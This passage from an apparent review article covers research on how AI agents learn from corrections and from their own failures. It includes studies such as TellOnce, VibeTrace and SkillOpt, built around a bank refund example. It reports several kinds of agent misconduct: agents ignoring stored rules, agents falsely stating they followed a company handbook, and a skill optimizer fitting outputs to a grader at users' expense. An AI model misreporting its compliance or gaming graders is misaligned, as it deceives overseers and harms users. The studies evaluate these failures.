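*Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) detects corrections by searching for words such as "wrong", "actually" and "instead", and uses a language model when the words don't settle it. If the bank's supervisor tells the agent, "You should have opened a ticket before refunding this," none of these words appear, so the model would have to decide whether this is a correction.

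Many corrections should apply only to the case that prompted them. If the supervisor says "send this one by cheque", the agent should not send every later payment by cheque. The Microsoft engineers asked themselves whether a mistake could plausibly recur in a different context, and a missing ticket clearly could.

The next step is to compare the failed and corrected runs, which may differ in more than the ticket. If the corrected run also has the right spelling of the customer's surname at step 2, a careless comparison could produce a rule about spelling. Vahdat and Vaezipoor use a model to find the point where knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake, and attach the rule there. In the refund case, that point is just before step 5.

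The system then writes the rule. Tablan and colleagues' banking agent stores its lessons as sentences of the form "WHEN this situation, THEN this action", but a rule also needs limits.

| | Good rule | Over-general rule |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The agent is about to refund a charge that a customer disputes | The agent is about to pay money into a customer's account |
| Action | Open a ticket first | Open a ticket first |
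| Scope | Customer disputes only, and not fees that the bank reverses on its own initiative | Not stated |
| Effect on the $84 refund | Correct | Correct |
| Effect on an overdraft fee that the bank reverses | No ticket | A ticket for a dispute that doesn't exist |

When two rules both fix the original case, rerunning that case cannot show how they differ. Someone has to test them on a case they should not affect.

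When a rule doesn't state its scope, the model has to infer it. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) gave two models twelve written rules for small programming tasks. The rules were designed for the experiment rather than drawn from user corrections. One required a function to keep the numeric type of its input, so that a decimal would give a decimal result. Another required an error for invalid input, including "type violations". With all twelve rules in view, both models classified the decimal 3.5 as a type violation and rejected it. When Mitsui removed the invalid-input rule, both models handled 3.5 correctly again, while removing any of the other ten made no difference. In a small comparison on 19 task-model combinations, rules that stated their scope worked every time, while the broad version failed once or twice depending on the input.

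Stating the reason seems to help the agent less. Vahdat and Vaezipoor added a one-sentence reason to each of their rules, and compliance stayed flat or fell slightly on every model they tried. Sometimes the model overrode the rule after reasoning about why it existed. The agent may not need to read that auditors match refunds to tickets, but the bank should still record it so that whoever maintains the rules can tell when this one has lost its purpose.

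A new rule also has to fit with the old ones. *Trace2Policy* (2026), which refines an agent's rules by comparing its decisions with known answers, sorts errors into three kinds: no rule covers the case, a matching rule gives the wrong action, or several matching rules contradict each other. The refund error was of the first kind, because no rule covered the case before the correction. If the library already has a rule against opening tickets for fees that the bank reverses, the over-general rule would contradict it in every such case, but the good rule would not.

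The Microsoft team found a similar contradiction. One of their rules required the agent to close every resource of a certain type after use, and another forbade it to close a kind of network connection that the framework manages itself. The engineers noticed the problem during a code review and narrowed the broader rule. Software that only compares the wording of rules might have missed it. Mitsui asked both models which existing rule conflicted with the one about numeric types, and neither found the conflict in five attempts. Running the function on 3.5 exposed it immediately. This is a single conflict, but it suggests keeping a few past cases and rerunning them whenever a rule is added to the bank.

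Finally, the agent has to receive the rule when it needs it. Many systems retrieve the rules closest in meaning to the request, but the next customer may write only "I never bought this", which doesn't mention tickets. Vahdat and Vaezipoor found that retrieval by meaning works for rules about the subject matter but not for rules about format, such as adding a currency symbol, because format rules resemble no particular request. Their system supplies format rules at the start and searches for other rules again between tool calls, when the agent knows more. The bank's agent confirms the wrong charge at step 4, so a search at that point could bring up the ticket rule in time.

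The rule can be written as text or as code. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026) describes a robotics system of each kind. DROC, the earlier system, stores people's verbal corrections as text and retrieves them later. The newer MEMO combines corrections from several users and tasks into reusable code functions.

### VibeTrace: turning a forked run into a skill

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, a tool for correcting a coding agent partway through a run and turning the correction into a skill. It displays each run as a diagram of actions, with failed actions in red. A user who finds a mistake can fork the run at any earlier step. VibeTrace keeps everything before that step, and the agent continues along a new branch with the user's feedback. The old branch stays visible for comparison. Users can also comment on a step or on the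 final outcome.

At the bank, the supervisor would fork the run after step 4 and write "open a ticket first". Forking works better for code than for payments, because software can restore a file but the $84 has already reached the customer, so the bank would have to run the new branch in a test system.

A language model then scores the run and the feedback from 0 to 1 on reusability, informativeness and safety. Reusability is whether the lesson applies beyond the present task. Informativeness is whether the feedback implies a definite change in behaviour, which "be more careful" does not. Safety is whether the agent can repeat the behaviour without breaking the user's constraints or causing unwanted side effects. Skipping the ticket whenever a customer is in a hurry would fail on safety. In the experiments, an interaction had to score at least 0.34 on reusability, 0.50 on informativeness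 and 0.60 on safety. An over-general rule might score higher on reusability than a correct one, since it seems to apply to more cases.

If the interaction passes, the model proposes one or more patches to the skill library. Each patch describes the situation, what the agent should do differently and how it should proceed, and it keeps a link to the original run and feedback. It performs one of four operations:

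- *Create* adds a skill, such as the ticket rule after the $84 case.
- *Revise* changes an existing skill, for example to exclude fees that the bank reverses.
- *Merge* combines overlapping skills, such as separate ticket rules for disputed card payments and disputed transfers.
- *Remove* deletes a skill that is obsolete or conflicts with others, as when the bank drops its ticket requirement.

Every patch q must also pass a quality gate. The model predicts its reusability and correctness, written together as h(q), and the relative saving ρ that it will bring in tokens (the units of text a model processes), time and tool calls. Each saving lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value means extra cost. The score is

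Score(q) = 𝟙[h(q) ≥ α] · [max(0, ρ_token) · max(0, ρ_time) · max(0, ρ_call)]^(1/3)

The first factor is 1 if both quality scores reach their thresholds α, which Yan and colleagues set at 0.50, and 0 otherwise. A large saving therefore can't make up for an unreliable lesson. The second factor is the geometric mean of the three predicted savings. For savings of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, the mean is (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.4)^(1/3) = 0.2. After each task, VibeTrace applies up to three of the highest-scoring patches that score at least 0.10.

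The gate could reject the ticket rule even if the rule is correct. In the failed run, the agent made one useless attempt to close a ticket and then created one. In the correct run, it opens a ticket and closes it, which also takes two calls. If the model predicts no saving in tool calls, the whole product is zero and the gate rejects the rule. Many professional rules exist to make people take an extra step, so a bank would need a gate that lets correctness outweigh extra tool calls. VibeTrace also doesn't rerun tasks at this stage to measure the savings, so the gate relies on the accuracy of the model's predictions.

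Yan and colleagues tested the skills on SWE-bench Verified. VibeTrace started with no skills and updated its library over 30 learning tasks. The researchers then froze the library and ran the agent five times on 20 held-out tasks from related parts of the same software projects. The pass rate rose from 65.0% without skills to 68.0%, and the cost per task fell by 15.5%. Skills that VibeTrace built from the runs alone, without feedback, left the pass rate at 65.0% and cut the cost by about 6.5%.

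The gain in the pass rate is three more successes in 100 attempts, about as large as the variation between runs. The saving is more convincing, but it provides little evidence about human corrections because no person gave feedback. Whenever the benchmark's verifier rejected a run, the experiment forked it with the same fixed hint to look more carefully for the root cause and make a minimal fix, and the verifier then judged the new branch. The hint contained nothing about the particular mistake, so the agent was in effect told only that it had failed and given another try. The benchmark did not test an expert's knowledge of where to fork a run and what to say.

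A separate study tested whether VibeTrace makes runs easier for people to read. Twenty participants with experience of coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done, where it had gone wrong and why. They used VibeTrace's diagram for half of the questions and the ordinary text log for the rest. With the diagram, they answered 95% correctly and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the log. This would help experts who review many failures, although choosing an answer from a list is easier than diagnosing a mistake unaided, and each trace showed only part of a session.

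In one real case, a correction became a skill that the agent later reused. A participant was building a web application for meal suggestions when the agent chose the colours and visual style without asking. He forked the run just before development began, which kept the earlier discussion of features, and told the agent to agree on a design with him first. VibeTrace turned this correction into a skill for projects where the visual direction is still open, and the agent applied it in his next similar project. The skill kept a sensible scope, but it recorded one user's preference, and the example doesn't show how often this works.

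### Having a correction and following it

A well-written rule that reaches the agent at the right moment may still have no effect. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with real corrections. The researchers found 142 cases in which a person corrected a coding agent, in 32 long transcripts of that person's work over about two months. From these they made 19 held-out tasks with 29 checks on whether the agent followed the person's preferences, such as removing temporary files before finishing. The rules and memories they gave the agents came only from the other 123 cases. They tested six models under five conditions.

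| What the agent received | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit scope, plus checks on the agent's behaviour | 70.1% |

An agent can have a correction in its context and still not follow it. With every rule in its context, the average agent failed 45% of the checks. Agents did no better when they saw only the relevant rules, so too much text was not the main problem. In many failures, the agent acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in its plan but did not carry it out. Some agents treated the rule as less important than finishing the task. Zhang and Lin observed the same difficulty in an agent that left a ticket field empty despite a written instruction.

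The 70.1% in the last row reflects both clearer rules and a checker that could point out violations, so the table does not show how much each contributed. The rates also depend on one person's preferences, most of which were working habits that any competent programmer could follow. Compliance with rules that need professional judgement could be lower.

Other studies find the same gap with different kinds of text. When Vahdat and Vaezipoor left the conversation with their corrections in the agent's context, it complied 69% of the time. Adding their compiled rules raised compliance to 90%. Some of that gain was in scenarios with no human correction, where the lesson came from the agent's failed tool calls, so rewriting the corrections accounts for less than the full 21 points.

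Agents aren't much better at following standing instructions that weren't written in response to a mistake. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared the instruction files of 268 software repositories with 6,541 changes that agents had made there. The agents complied more often than not, but followed some instructions consistently and others essentially never. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), agents working with a long company handbook often carried out a check it required and then acted against the result. In nearly all the failed runs, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook. A supervisor therefore can't rely on the agent's own report to find out whether it applied the ticket rule.

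### TellOnce: attaching a check to the rule

Zhou and colleagues try to close this gap with TellOnce. When the user sends a message, a language model first checks that message alone for a possible correction. If it finds one, it reads the recent conversation to work out what the user meant, and it must support any lasting rule with the user's exact words. It also separates temporary exceptions from lasting changes. "Be detailed this time" does not change a stored preference for short answers, but "from now on, be more detailed" does. The system then keeps, revises or replaces existing rules or adds a new one, and it deletes a requirement only if the user explicitly withdraws it.

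The researchers wrote 192 test instructions based on recurring behaviours in correction logs. The system accepted 113 of the 120 it should have kept, rejected all 48 that concerned only the current task, and deferred all 24 that left unclear when the rule should apply. A deferred correction does not become an active rule until its meaning is clear. If a supervisor said only "tickets matter", for example, the system would probably defer the correction.

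TellOnce next tries to turn each rule into a check. Ordinary code checks a few simple rules, such as a word limit. It can handle only rules without conditions or exceptions, so a language model would have to check the ticket rule. The check specifies when the rule applies, what evidence the checker needs and what counts as a violation. If TellOnce can't build a reliable check, it still gives the agent the rule as guidance, but it leaves ambiguous rules inactive.

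Before TellOnce uses a check, it generates three to nine examples. For the ticket rule, these might include a run that opens a ticket and then refunds a disputed charge, a run that refunds first, and a run that reverses an overdraft fee, to which the rule doesn't apply. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the expected answers, and then the check runs on them. TellOnce activates the check only if every label and every result matches the expected answer. After a failure, it can revise the check for up to three rounds.

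This validation can show that the check matches the rule, but not that the rule is right. If TellOnce has stored "open a ticket before paying any money into an account", both model calls will label the overdraft fee without a ticket as a violation, and the check will pass validation. The requirement to quote the user is the best protection against this, but it fails if the supervisor's own words were too broad.

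When the agent works on a later task, TellOnce selects the rules that seem relevant and can check the agent's behaviour before an action, after it has produced a file, or before it delivers its answer. For the refund, a check before step 5 can block the payment, while a check at the end can only report that the money has been sent. If there isn't enough evidence, the checker returns "unknown", which doesn't block the agent.

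TellOnce also tells the agent to put the user's current instructions ahead of learned rules. This is sensible for personal preferences but wrong for the bank, where no customer or clerk should be able to waive an audit requirement. Agents in *HANDBOOK.md* often failed by letting a plausible request override a standing policy.

### TellOnce with simulated users

The main experiments used two benchmarks: ClawArena, in which agents work with information that changes during the task, and the travel-planning part of MemoryArena. The corrections came from three simulated users, each a language model (GPT-6 Luna) with a hidden profile of preferences. Each could correct the agent at most once per question during learning. Zhou and colleagues then froze what the agent had learned and tested the agent on new tasks without further corrections. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the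 agent violated at least one preference. PGMem, another memory system, was the strongest of the competing methods.

| Agent and benchmark | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's selected rules, as text only | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
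| GPT-5.6 Luna, travel planning | 56.5% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, travel planning | 56.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, travel planning | 37.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

In travel planning, the written rules account for nearly all of the improvement, and checking lowers violations by at most another 2.7 points. On ClawArena, the written rules alone lower violations by about 14 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by at least 44 points for each GPT model, compared with no memory. Checking lowers them by 15 to 16 points for every agent. So whether a developer needs checking seems to depend mostly on the task, and a good written rule is sometimes enough.

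The agents became more obedient, but their task scores stayed about the same. Zhou and colleagues also tried feedback about the quality of the work, again from a simulated user, on coding tasks. The agent's score for its first answer on new tasks rose by less than two points.

GPT-6 Luna simulated the users, wrote the rules, ran the checks and judged the final answers for violations. It judged the answers in a separate call, without access to the check results, but a model's judgements probably tend to match its own earlier standards, which could favour TellOnce over methods without a checker. TellOnce's extra checks also used more computation, and the comparison did not control for this.

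The researchers compared the simulated users with five AI researchers at 790 moments in real conversations. The simulators predicted well when a person would make a correction (an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect). But when the person had made one, the simulator's correction expressed the same preference only 67% of the time. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how well agents retain corrections than of what people would have told them.

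Two further tests suggest limits to how far this can scale. Of 31 clearly stated rules, 19 could not be checked reliably from what the system could observe, and TellOnce correctly built no checks for them. Of the other 12, 8 ended up with a check that passed validation. Selection also became less accurate as the library grew. With 47 rules, TellOnce found 93.3% of the relevant ones, and with 497 it found 80.0%. The share of selected rules that were relevant fell from 84.8% to 70.2%. If a bank with hundreds of procedures also found only 80% of the relevant rules, the agent would not receive the other fifth, and it might not obey the ones it did receive.

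For a rule as definite as the ticket requirement, the bank could avoid both problems by changing its refund software to reject any refund on a disputed charge without an open ticket. The agent would then get an error message at step 5 whether or not it had read the rule. *HANDBOOK.md* recommends hard controls of this kind, outside the model, for the near term.

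## How far can an agent improve from its own failures?

In the refund example, a supervisor knew about the ticket rule and told the agent. In self-improvement, the agent or the software around it works out the lesson from the agent's own attempts, without a supervisor. Nearly all such methods still use outside feedback, usually a verifier's verdict or a stronger model's analysis of the run, and their results depend heavily on it.

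### Reflections and stored lessons

The simplest approach is to have the agent explain its failure in words and try again. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had a language model write a short reflection on each failed run, and gave the agent its last few reflections when it retried the same task. On the household game ALFWorld, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. An agent that retried without reflecting stopped improving after about six rounds.

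The agent received a small but important amount of outside information. The game signalled when a task was complete, and a hand-written rule triggered a reflection when the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps. On questions about Wikipedia articles, the agent learned after every attempt whether its answer matched the benchmark's answer key. It stopped once it was right, so it revised only wrong answers. Reflection still helped, raising the score on these questions by 8 points more than showing the agent its previous attempt did.

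At the bank, the agent would see that it couldn't close a ticket at step 11 because no ticket existed. It might well conclude that it should create a ticket before closing one, which is true but would still leave the refund at the wrong point in the sequence. After more failures, it might find the right order. Reflexion allows this by repeating the task, but a bank can't refund the same customer twelve times while the agent learns the order.

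*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) stores lessons from an agent's attempts for use in later tasks. The agent attempts each task once. A language model then judges whether the attempt succeeded, without an answer key, and writes down strategies from successes and pitfalls from failures. For each new task, the agent retrieves the lessons closest to it in meaning. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working websites, this raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

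This method needs the least outside help of those in this section. The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks, but the agent's results hardly changed when the researchers simulated judges with between 70% and 90% accuracy. Most of the gain came from lessons from successful runs, though. The agent solved 39.0% of the shopping tasks without a memory store, 46.5% with lessons from successes, and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well.

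### Editing a skill against a score

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests every change to an agent's skill before keeping it, because a stored lesson can sound sensible and still do harm. The agent works through a batch of training tasks with its current skill, and the benchmark scores each run. An optimizer model reads the runs in small groups, looks for recurring mistakes, and proposes additions, deletions and replacements. By default, at most four of these edits go into the new version, which the agent then uses on a separate set of validation tasks. SkillOpt keeps the new version only if it scores strictly higher than the old one. Otherwise, it records the failed edits so that the optimizer can avoid repeating them.

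With GPT-5.5 as both agent and optimizer, the average score on held-out tasks from six benchmarks rose from 58.8% to 82.3%. Scores rose from 41.8% to 80.7% on spreadsheet tasks and, after a single accepted update, from 33.1% to 72.1% on questions about office documents. Smaller agents improved most when GPT-5.5 edited their skills, but they still achieved 56% to 74% of that gain when their own model did the editing.

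Both the training tasks and the validation tasks need a score. According to Microsoft's *SkillOpt* announcement, the method applies wherever there is automatic evaluation or a reliable verifier. The score also determines what the agent learns. The spreadsheet benchmark's grader reads the values in cells, so SkillOpt trained the agent to write in calculated values even when the request mentioned formulas. That earns points, but an accountant who has to update the figures next month may need the formulas. The validation gate can't detect this problem because it uses the same grader.

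### Turning failed runs into training data

An agent can also be trained on its failed runs. In *Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an agent explored many branches of each task, producing good and bad runs that shared their opening steps. The environment's final reward determined which runs were good. The agent then read each bad run and identified the first action it could recognise as wrong. The software cut the run there, inserted one of ten hand-written admissions of error, and continued with the good branch. The agent was then trained to produce the admission and the good steps, but not the mistakes.

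After three rounds of exploring and training, the average score of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on shopping, school science and crafting-game tasks rose from 20.0 to 70.7. The average reached only 62.4 when the researchers attached the good branch to the end of the whole bad run instead of cutting the bad run in the middle. The agent located its own errors without a human or a stronger model, but it relied on the environment to identify which runs were good.

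The spliced run never happened, which can be a problem because the good branch continues from the point where the two runs parted, not from the situation the mistake created. At the bank, the spliced record would show a refund of $84, an admission of error, a new ticket and a second refund of $84, with no reversal in between. A supervisor's takeover would include the reversal. Splicing suits environments where a wrong move does little more than waste time.

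*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) keeps the failed run and rewrites the task to fit it. For example, if a user asks for a supplier under a certain price, the agent may compare seven suppliers but can only find one priced just above the limit. That run fails the original task but would be a good answer to a request for a price comparison. GPT-4o mini works out what a failed run achieved and writes a matching request. The pair is kept only if a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters judges that the run fulfils the request. Both models are stronger than GPT-3.5 Turbo, the agent that produced the failures. Three human annotators judged 97.1% of the accepted pairs from WebArena to be valid.

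A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 17.8% of held-out WebArena tasks after training on successful runs alone, and 26.5% after training on the relabelled failures as well. Relabelling 3,000 failures cost $2.98. A second round of collecting and relabelling added only 1.4 points, and a third added 0.3.

Relabelling works well when the requirement the agent missed applied only to one request, like the price limit. But the bank's ticket rule applies to every disputed charge. Relabelling the failed run as "refund this customer's disputed charge" would turn it into a training example that teaches the mistake, and judges who didn't know the rule would accept it.

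### The case for automation

An automatic method can generate far more training runs than experts could review. In its first round, Agent-R produced 5,500 spliced runs from 300 shopping tasks. Experts took close to half an hour to label each failure in a study by Zhang, Yin and their co-authors. At that rate, just marking the error in each of 5,500 runs would take about 2,500 hours.

Practising on more tasks can help. On the spreadsheet benchmark, SkillOpt reached 47.5% when it learned from one example, 69.0% with a fifth of the training tasks, and 78.0% with all of them. SkillOpt also measures whether each change helps on other tasks, whereas a supervisor who types a correction usually finds out much later, if at all. So if an easy-to-run verifier captures what users want and the agent sometimes succeeds, it makes sense to let the agent practise first and have the expert correct the failures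 that remain.

The agent's occasional successes matter as much as the verifier. Agent-R can't splice a failed run onto a good branch if the search never finds one, and most of ReasoningBank's improvement came from lessons about successes. The agent may rarely succeed on hard, unfamiliar tasks, where an expert's help would be most valuable.

### Learning from failures alone

In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose lessons could come only from failed runs. Each agent started with no lessons and worked through tasks that its model had already failed in all three attempts. The researchers hid all verdicts, scores and answers from the agent and from the model that wrote the lessons, and didn't tell either of them that every run they learned from was a failure.

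The study tested ReasoningBank, SkillOpt and Evo-Harness, which keeps general strategies alongside procedures for particular types of task. SkillOpt had a small advantage because its validation gate still used scores, although the models never saw them. The four environments were ALFWorld, the simulated online shop WebShop, a corrected version of WebArena, and customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies. The study covered ten models, from a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5.6 Sol, but didn't test every model in every combination.

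After each update, the agent got one more attempt at each failed task the update was based on. It also periodically attempted held-out tasks with its lessons frozen. Agents repaired some of their failures but rarely got better at new tasks. On the WebArena sites, they repaired between 3.5% and 15.4% of the failed tasks, but most finished at or below their starting score on the held-out tasks. One Qwen model repaired 11.1% of its failures on a discussion forum, while its held-out success rate fell from 55.6% to 48.1%.

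That fall is only two tasks out of 27, so a single result of this size means little. But the pattern recurred across the three frameworks and the four environments, and it persisted when the researchers extended the ALFWorld experiment to 800 tasks. One exception was on WebShop, where SkillOpt raised the held-out score of a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters from 21.6 to 32.2. The score of GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness fell from 31.1 to 23.8.

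To find out why, three paid annotators compared the lessons with the runs that produced them. They found four kinds of fault, and some lessons had several. The percentages below are the lowest and highest shares of reviewed updates with each fault, across frameworks and environments.

| Fault | Example | Qwen3.5 27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating part of the failure as a success | An agent wastes most of its steps on searching ten drawers, and the lesson recommends exhaustive searches. | 28–44% | 20–32% |
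| Blaming the wrong cause | An agent opens a shop category with a similar name, and the lesson recommends the same page check that had misled it. | 31–53% | 25–39% |
| Losing the conditions | "Go back before a new search" becomes "always go back from a results page". | 24–35% | 20–26% |
| Giving harmful instructions | After three failed explanations, hand the customer to a human, even if there are repairs left to try. | 33–43% | 23–27% |

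The stronger model made fewer of these errors but still made many. An agent following a bad lesson can also produce evidence that seems to support it. In one later run, a phone-support agent asked a customer to find menu items that didn't exist. When the customer couldn't find them, the agent cited the rule about three failed explanations and gave up.

Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had checked by hand and found correct, then tested them in five combinations of model, framework and environment. Agents repaired slightly more of their original failures in all five, but in four, held-out scores were still no better than with no lessons. The correct lessons remained tied to the steps and conditions of the tasks they came from. An expert who only approves or deletes an agent's lessons could therefore leave the main problem unsolved. The study didn't test whether experts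 could help more by rewriting the lessons with a better scope.

The researchers then relaxed the restrictions for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Feedback from the verifier helped only a little with new tasks, though some of it was detailed enough to be a correction from an answer key rather than just a verdict. For one failed customer-service task, it listed the expected actions, including the customer's new address. Letting the agent return to the environment to investigate its failure also brought modest gains, and 20 extra turns were not much better than 5.

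Successful runs helped more than failed ones. An agent that learned only from successes had the best final held-out score on all four WebArena sites, and on WebShop with SkillOpt. A mixture of successes and failures usually came second. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a success shows how useful actions fit together into a complete procedure, while a failure shows only what went wrong.

That is plausible, but the successful runs came from tasks the model had solved three times out of three, and the failed runs from tasks it had never solved. Lessons from easier, more typical tasks may simply suit the held-out tasks better. A cleaner test would compare successful and failed runs on the same tasks.

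### A wrong rule or an ignored one?

Diagnosis becomes harder once the agent has written instructions. Suppose the bank's skill contains the ticket rule, but the agent still refunds first. The verdict is the same as it would be if the rule were missing or wrong. The TellOnce experiments found that agents often ignore rules in their context. If the software that updates the skill treats every failure as the result of a bad instruction, it may rewrite a good one.

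*Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by checking each instruction individually. In its system, SkillPlumber, a model reads the run without being shown the verdict and labels each instruction as followed, not followed, or not covered because the situation never arose. If the agent skipped an instruction, a second model investigates why and whether following it would have helped. If the agent followed the instruction, the second model checks whether the instruction itself is wrong. The second model also predicts what its edit will change and compares the prediction with the next run.

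In the paper's illustration, a skill requires the agent to give a total in dollars. All the orders are in euros, so the agent decides that no conversion is needed. Its program then crashes because of a stray space, which the agent fixes before submitting a total in euros. The labels mark the skipped dollar instruction as the error, although someone checking the run for problems would notice the crash. The revision requires the agent to convert even when all the orders share one currency.

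SkillPlumber could revise skills up to five times per task and received a verifier's verdict after each run. With the revised skills, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each solved between 134 and 146 of 207 tasks, compared with 71 to 90 with the original skills, which the agents' own models had written. In a closer study of 52 initial failures with GPT-5.5, SkillPlumber repaired 24 with the labels and 19 without them. In the first revision, it changed 52% of the skipped instruction lines with the labels and 25% without them, while the share of followed lines it changed was about the same.

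These figures measure repair, because SkillPlumber revises and tests a skill on the same task. Some of the repairs are also due to luck. On one benchmark of 87 tasks, the GPT-5.5 agent solved 35 on the first attempt with its original skill. With five more attempts and no revisions, it solved 48 at least once, compared with 59 for SkillPlumber. Extra attempts alone could therefore explain about half of the apparent gain.

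Tan and colleagues also reran the final skills three times on the 52 initial failures. SkillPlumber's skills solved 22.0 on average, so most of its repairs still worked. SkillRevise, an earlier method, had repaired 17, but its final skills solved only 7.3 on average, barely more than the 7.0 that the original skills solved. Zhao and colleagues measured repair rates from a single retry, so some of those repairs may also have been luck.

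The labels are more useful when the agent skipped an instruction than when the instruction itself was bad. If the agent follows every instruction and still fails, it has to work out which one is wrong or what is missing, and the run may not contain the answer. For example, nothing in the refund run shows that auditors match each refund to an earlier ticket.

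## What does an expert's correction add?

A supervisor can explain the ticket rule to the bank's agent in one sentence, but an agent told only "this case failed" has to find the rule by trial and error. Information theory gives a rough measure of this difference in bits. One bit is the amount of information that settles a question with two equally likely answers, and a message that picks out one of N equally likely possibilities carries log₂ N bits.

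Suppose a failed run has T steps, the agent could choose among A actions at each step, and changing one action would have fixed the run.

| Signal | Most it can carry | With T = 32 and A = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | log₂ 2 | 1 bit |
| Location of the error | log₂ T | 5 bits |
| Right action at that step | log₂ A | 6 bits |

An expert who names both the step that went wrong and the right action supplies up to 11 bits of information. An agent told only whether each attempt passed or failed would need at least 11 attempts to learn as much. If it blindly changed one action at a time, it would have about 2,000 combinations of step and action to try and would need about 1,000 attempts on average to find the right one. Language models guess much better than that, so the expert's real advantage is smaller.

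But most verdicts carry less than one bit. In the banking experiment below, one agent succeeded in 6.4% of its attempts. For such an agent, a success is rare, so it carries about 4 bits, while a failure carries only −log₂ 0.936, or about 0.1 bits. The average is about a third of a bit per verdict. An agent that nearly always fails therefore learns very little from another failure verdict, which fits the earlier finding that agents learned more from successes than from failures.

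Bits measure how much a message narrows down the possibilities, not how useful it is. For example, the agents that Hu and colleagues tested often failed even when they were given the exact location of their errors.

The count also depends on a fixed list of possibilities, and much of what an expert knows isn't on the agent's list. For example, the clerks may all know that one branch records its refunds a day late, though nobody has written it down. The count leaves out reasons too. "Open a ticket" carries the same 6 bits whether the supervisor wants it for the auditors or simply prefers tidy records, but the reason determines which later cases need a ticket. An expert can also set priorities that can't be inferred from the record of a single failure, such as that a late refund is better than an undocumented one.

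A benchmark has a verifier because somebody decided in advance what the correct result was. For a legal memo or a reply to an angry customer, there is usually no such test, and an expert's judgement is the best available definition of success. In that kind of work, the expert supplies both the verdict on whether the agent succeeded and the correction.

### Verdicts and corrections on the same tasks

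In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan and colleagues directly compared verdicts with corrections. Their agent handled 97 banking tasks, each a conversation with a customer played by another language model. It could search about 700 policy documents, but nobody told it which rules applied. It attempted every task once in each of four rounds.

In the first condition, the agent kept no memory between attempts. In the second, it learned after each attempt whether it had succeeded, and wrote a lesson to a memory store. In the third, it also received the verified sequence of actions after each failure, with an automatic comparison to its own actions. The researchers ran all three conditions with Mistral Large, a model that organisations can host themselves. With Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, they skipped the second condition to save money.

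| Agent | Feedback | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once, of 97 | Newly solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | No memory | 6.4% | 13 | – |
| Mistral Large | Verdict | 10.3% | 16 | 5 of 84 |
| Mistral Large | Correction | 17.0% | 32 | 22 of 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No memory | 24.8% | 40 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Correction | 39.7% | 62 | 28 of 57 |

The last column counts only tasks that the same model had failed in all four attempts without memory.

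Mistral Large scored 6.7 points higher with corrections than with verdicts (95% interval 2.3 to 11.1). Performance improved between rounds, as expected if the feedback caused the gain. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth. With verdicts, the number solved rose from 5 to 14, and without memory it stayed about the same. Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48 with corrections.

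The corrections showed which action decided the case. They probably didn't help by supplying missing policies, since the agent could already search the complete policy documents. An expert may therefore be useful even at a company with a thorough manual.

The count of 22 newly solved tasks somewhat overstates the benefit of the corrections. The 84 tasks are those that Mistral Large failed four times without memory, and a fresh run without memory would probably have solved a few of them by luck. In the task-by-task results, the agent solved 3 of the 22 in the first round, before it had received any correction on them. It solved 13 of the 22 only once in four attempts.

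The comparison may also slightly understate the value of verdicts. When the agent failed and received no correction, its main lesson had to be a warning against what it had just done, and the instructions forbade it to guess the right answer. This kept false rules out of the store, but the agent might have learned more if it could have recorded a guess and tested it in the next round.

Mistral Large retained its successes better with verdicts alone than with corrections. After solving a task, it solved it again in the next round 88% of the time with verdicts and 65% of the time with corrections. Part of the reason is that the verdict-only agent could keep only solutions it had found itself, mostly to tasks within its ability, while corrections also produced successes on tasks it found much harder. But without memory, Mistral Large still repeated its successes 61% of the time, so it was hardly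 more consistent with corrections than without memory. These estimates are rough, and the interval for the 65% figure runs from 47% to 80%. Sonnet 5 did better, at 83% with corrections and 70% without memory.

The agent had to decide for itself to search the store, then recognise the relevant rule and follow it. It could therefore fail even after receiving the right answer, as in the TellOnce experiments.

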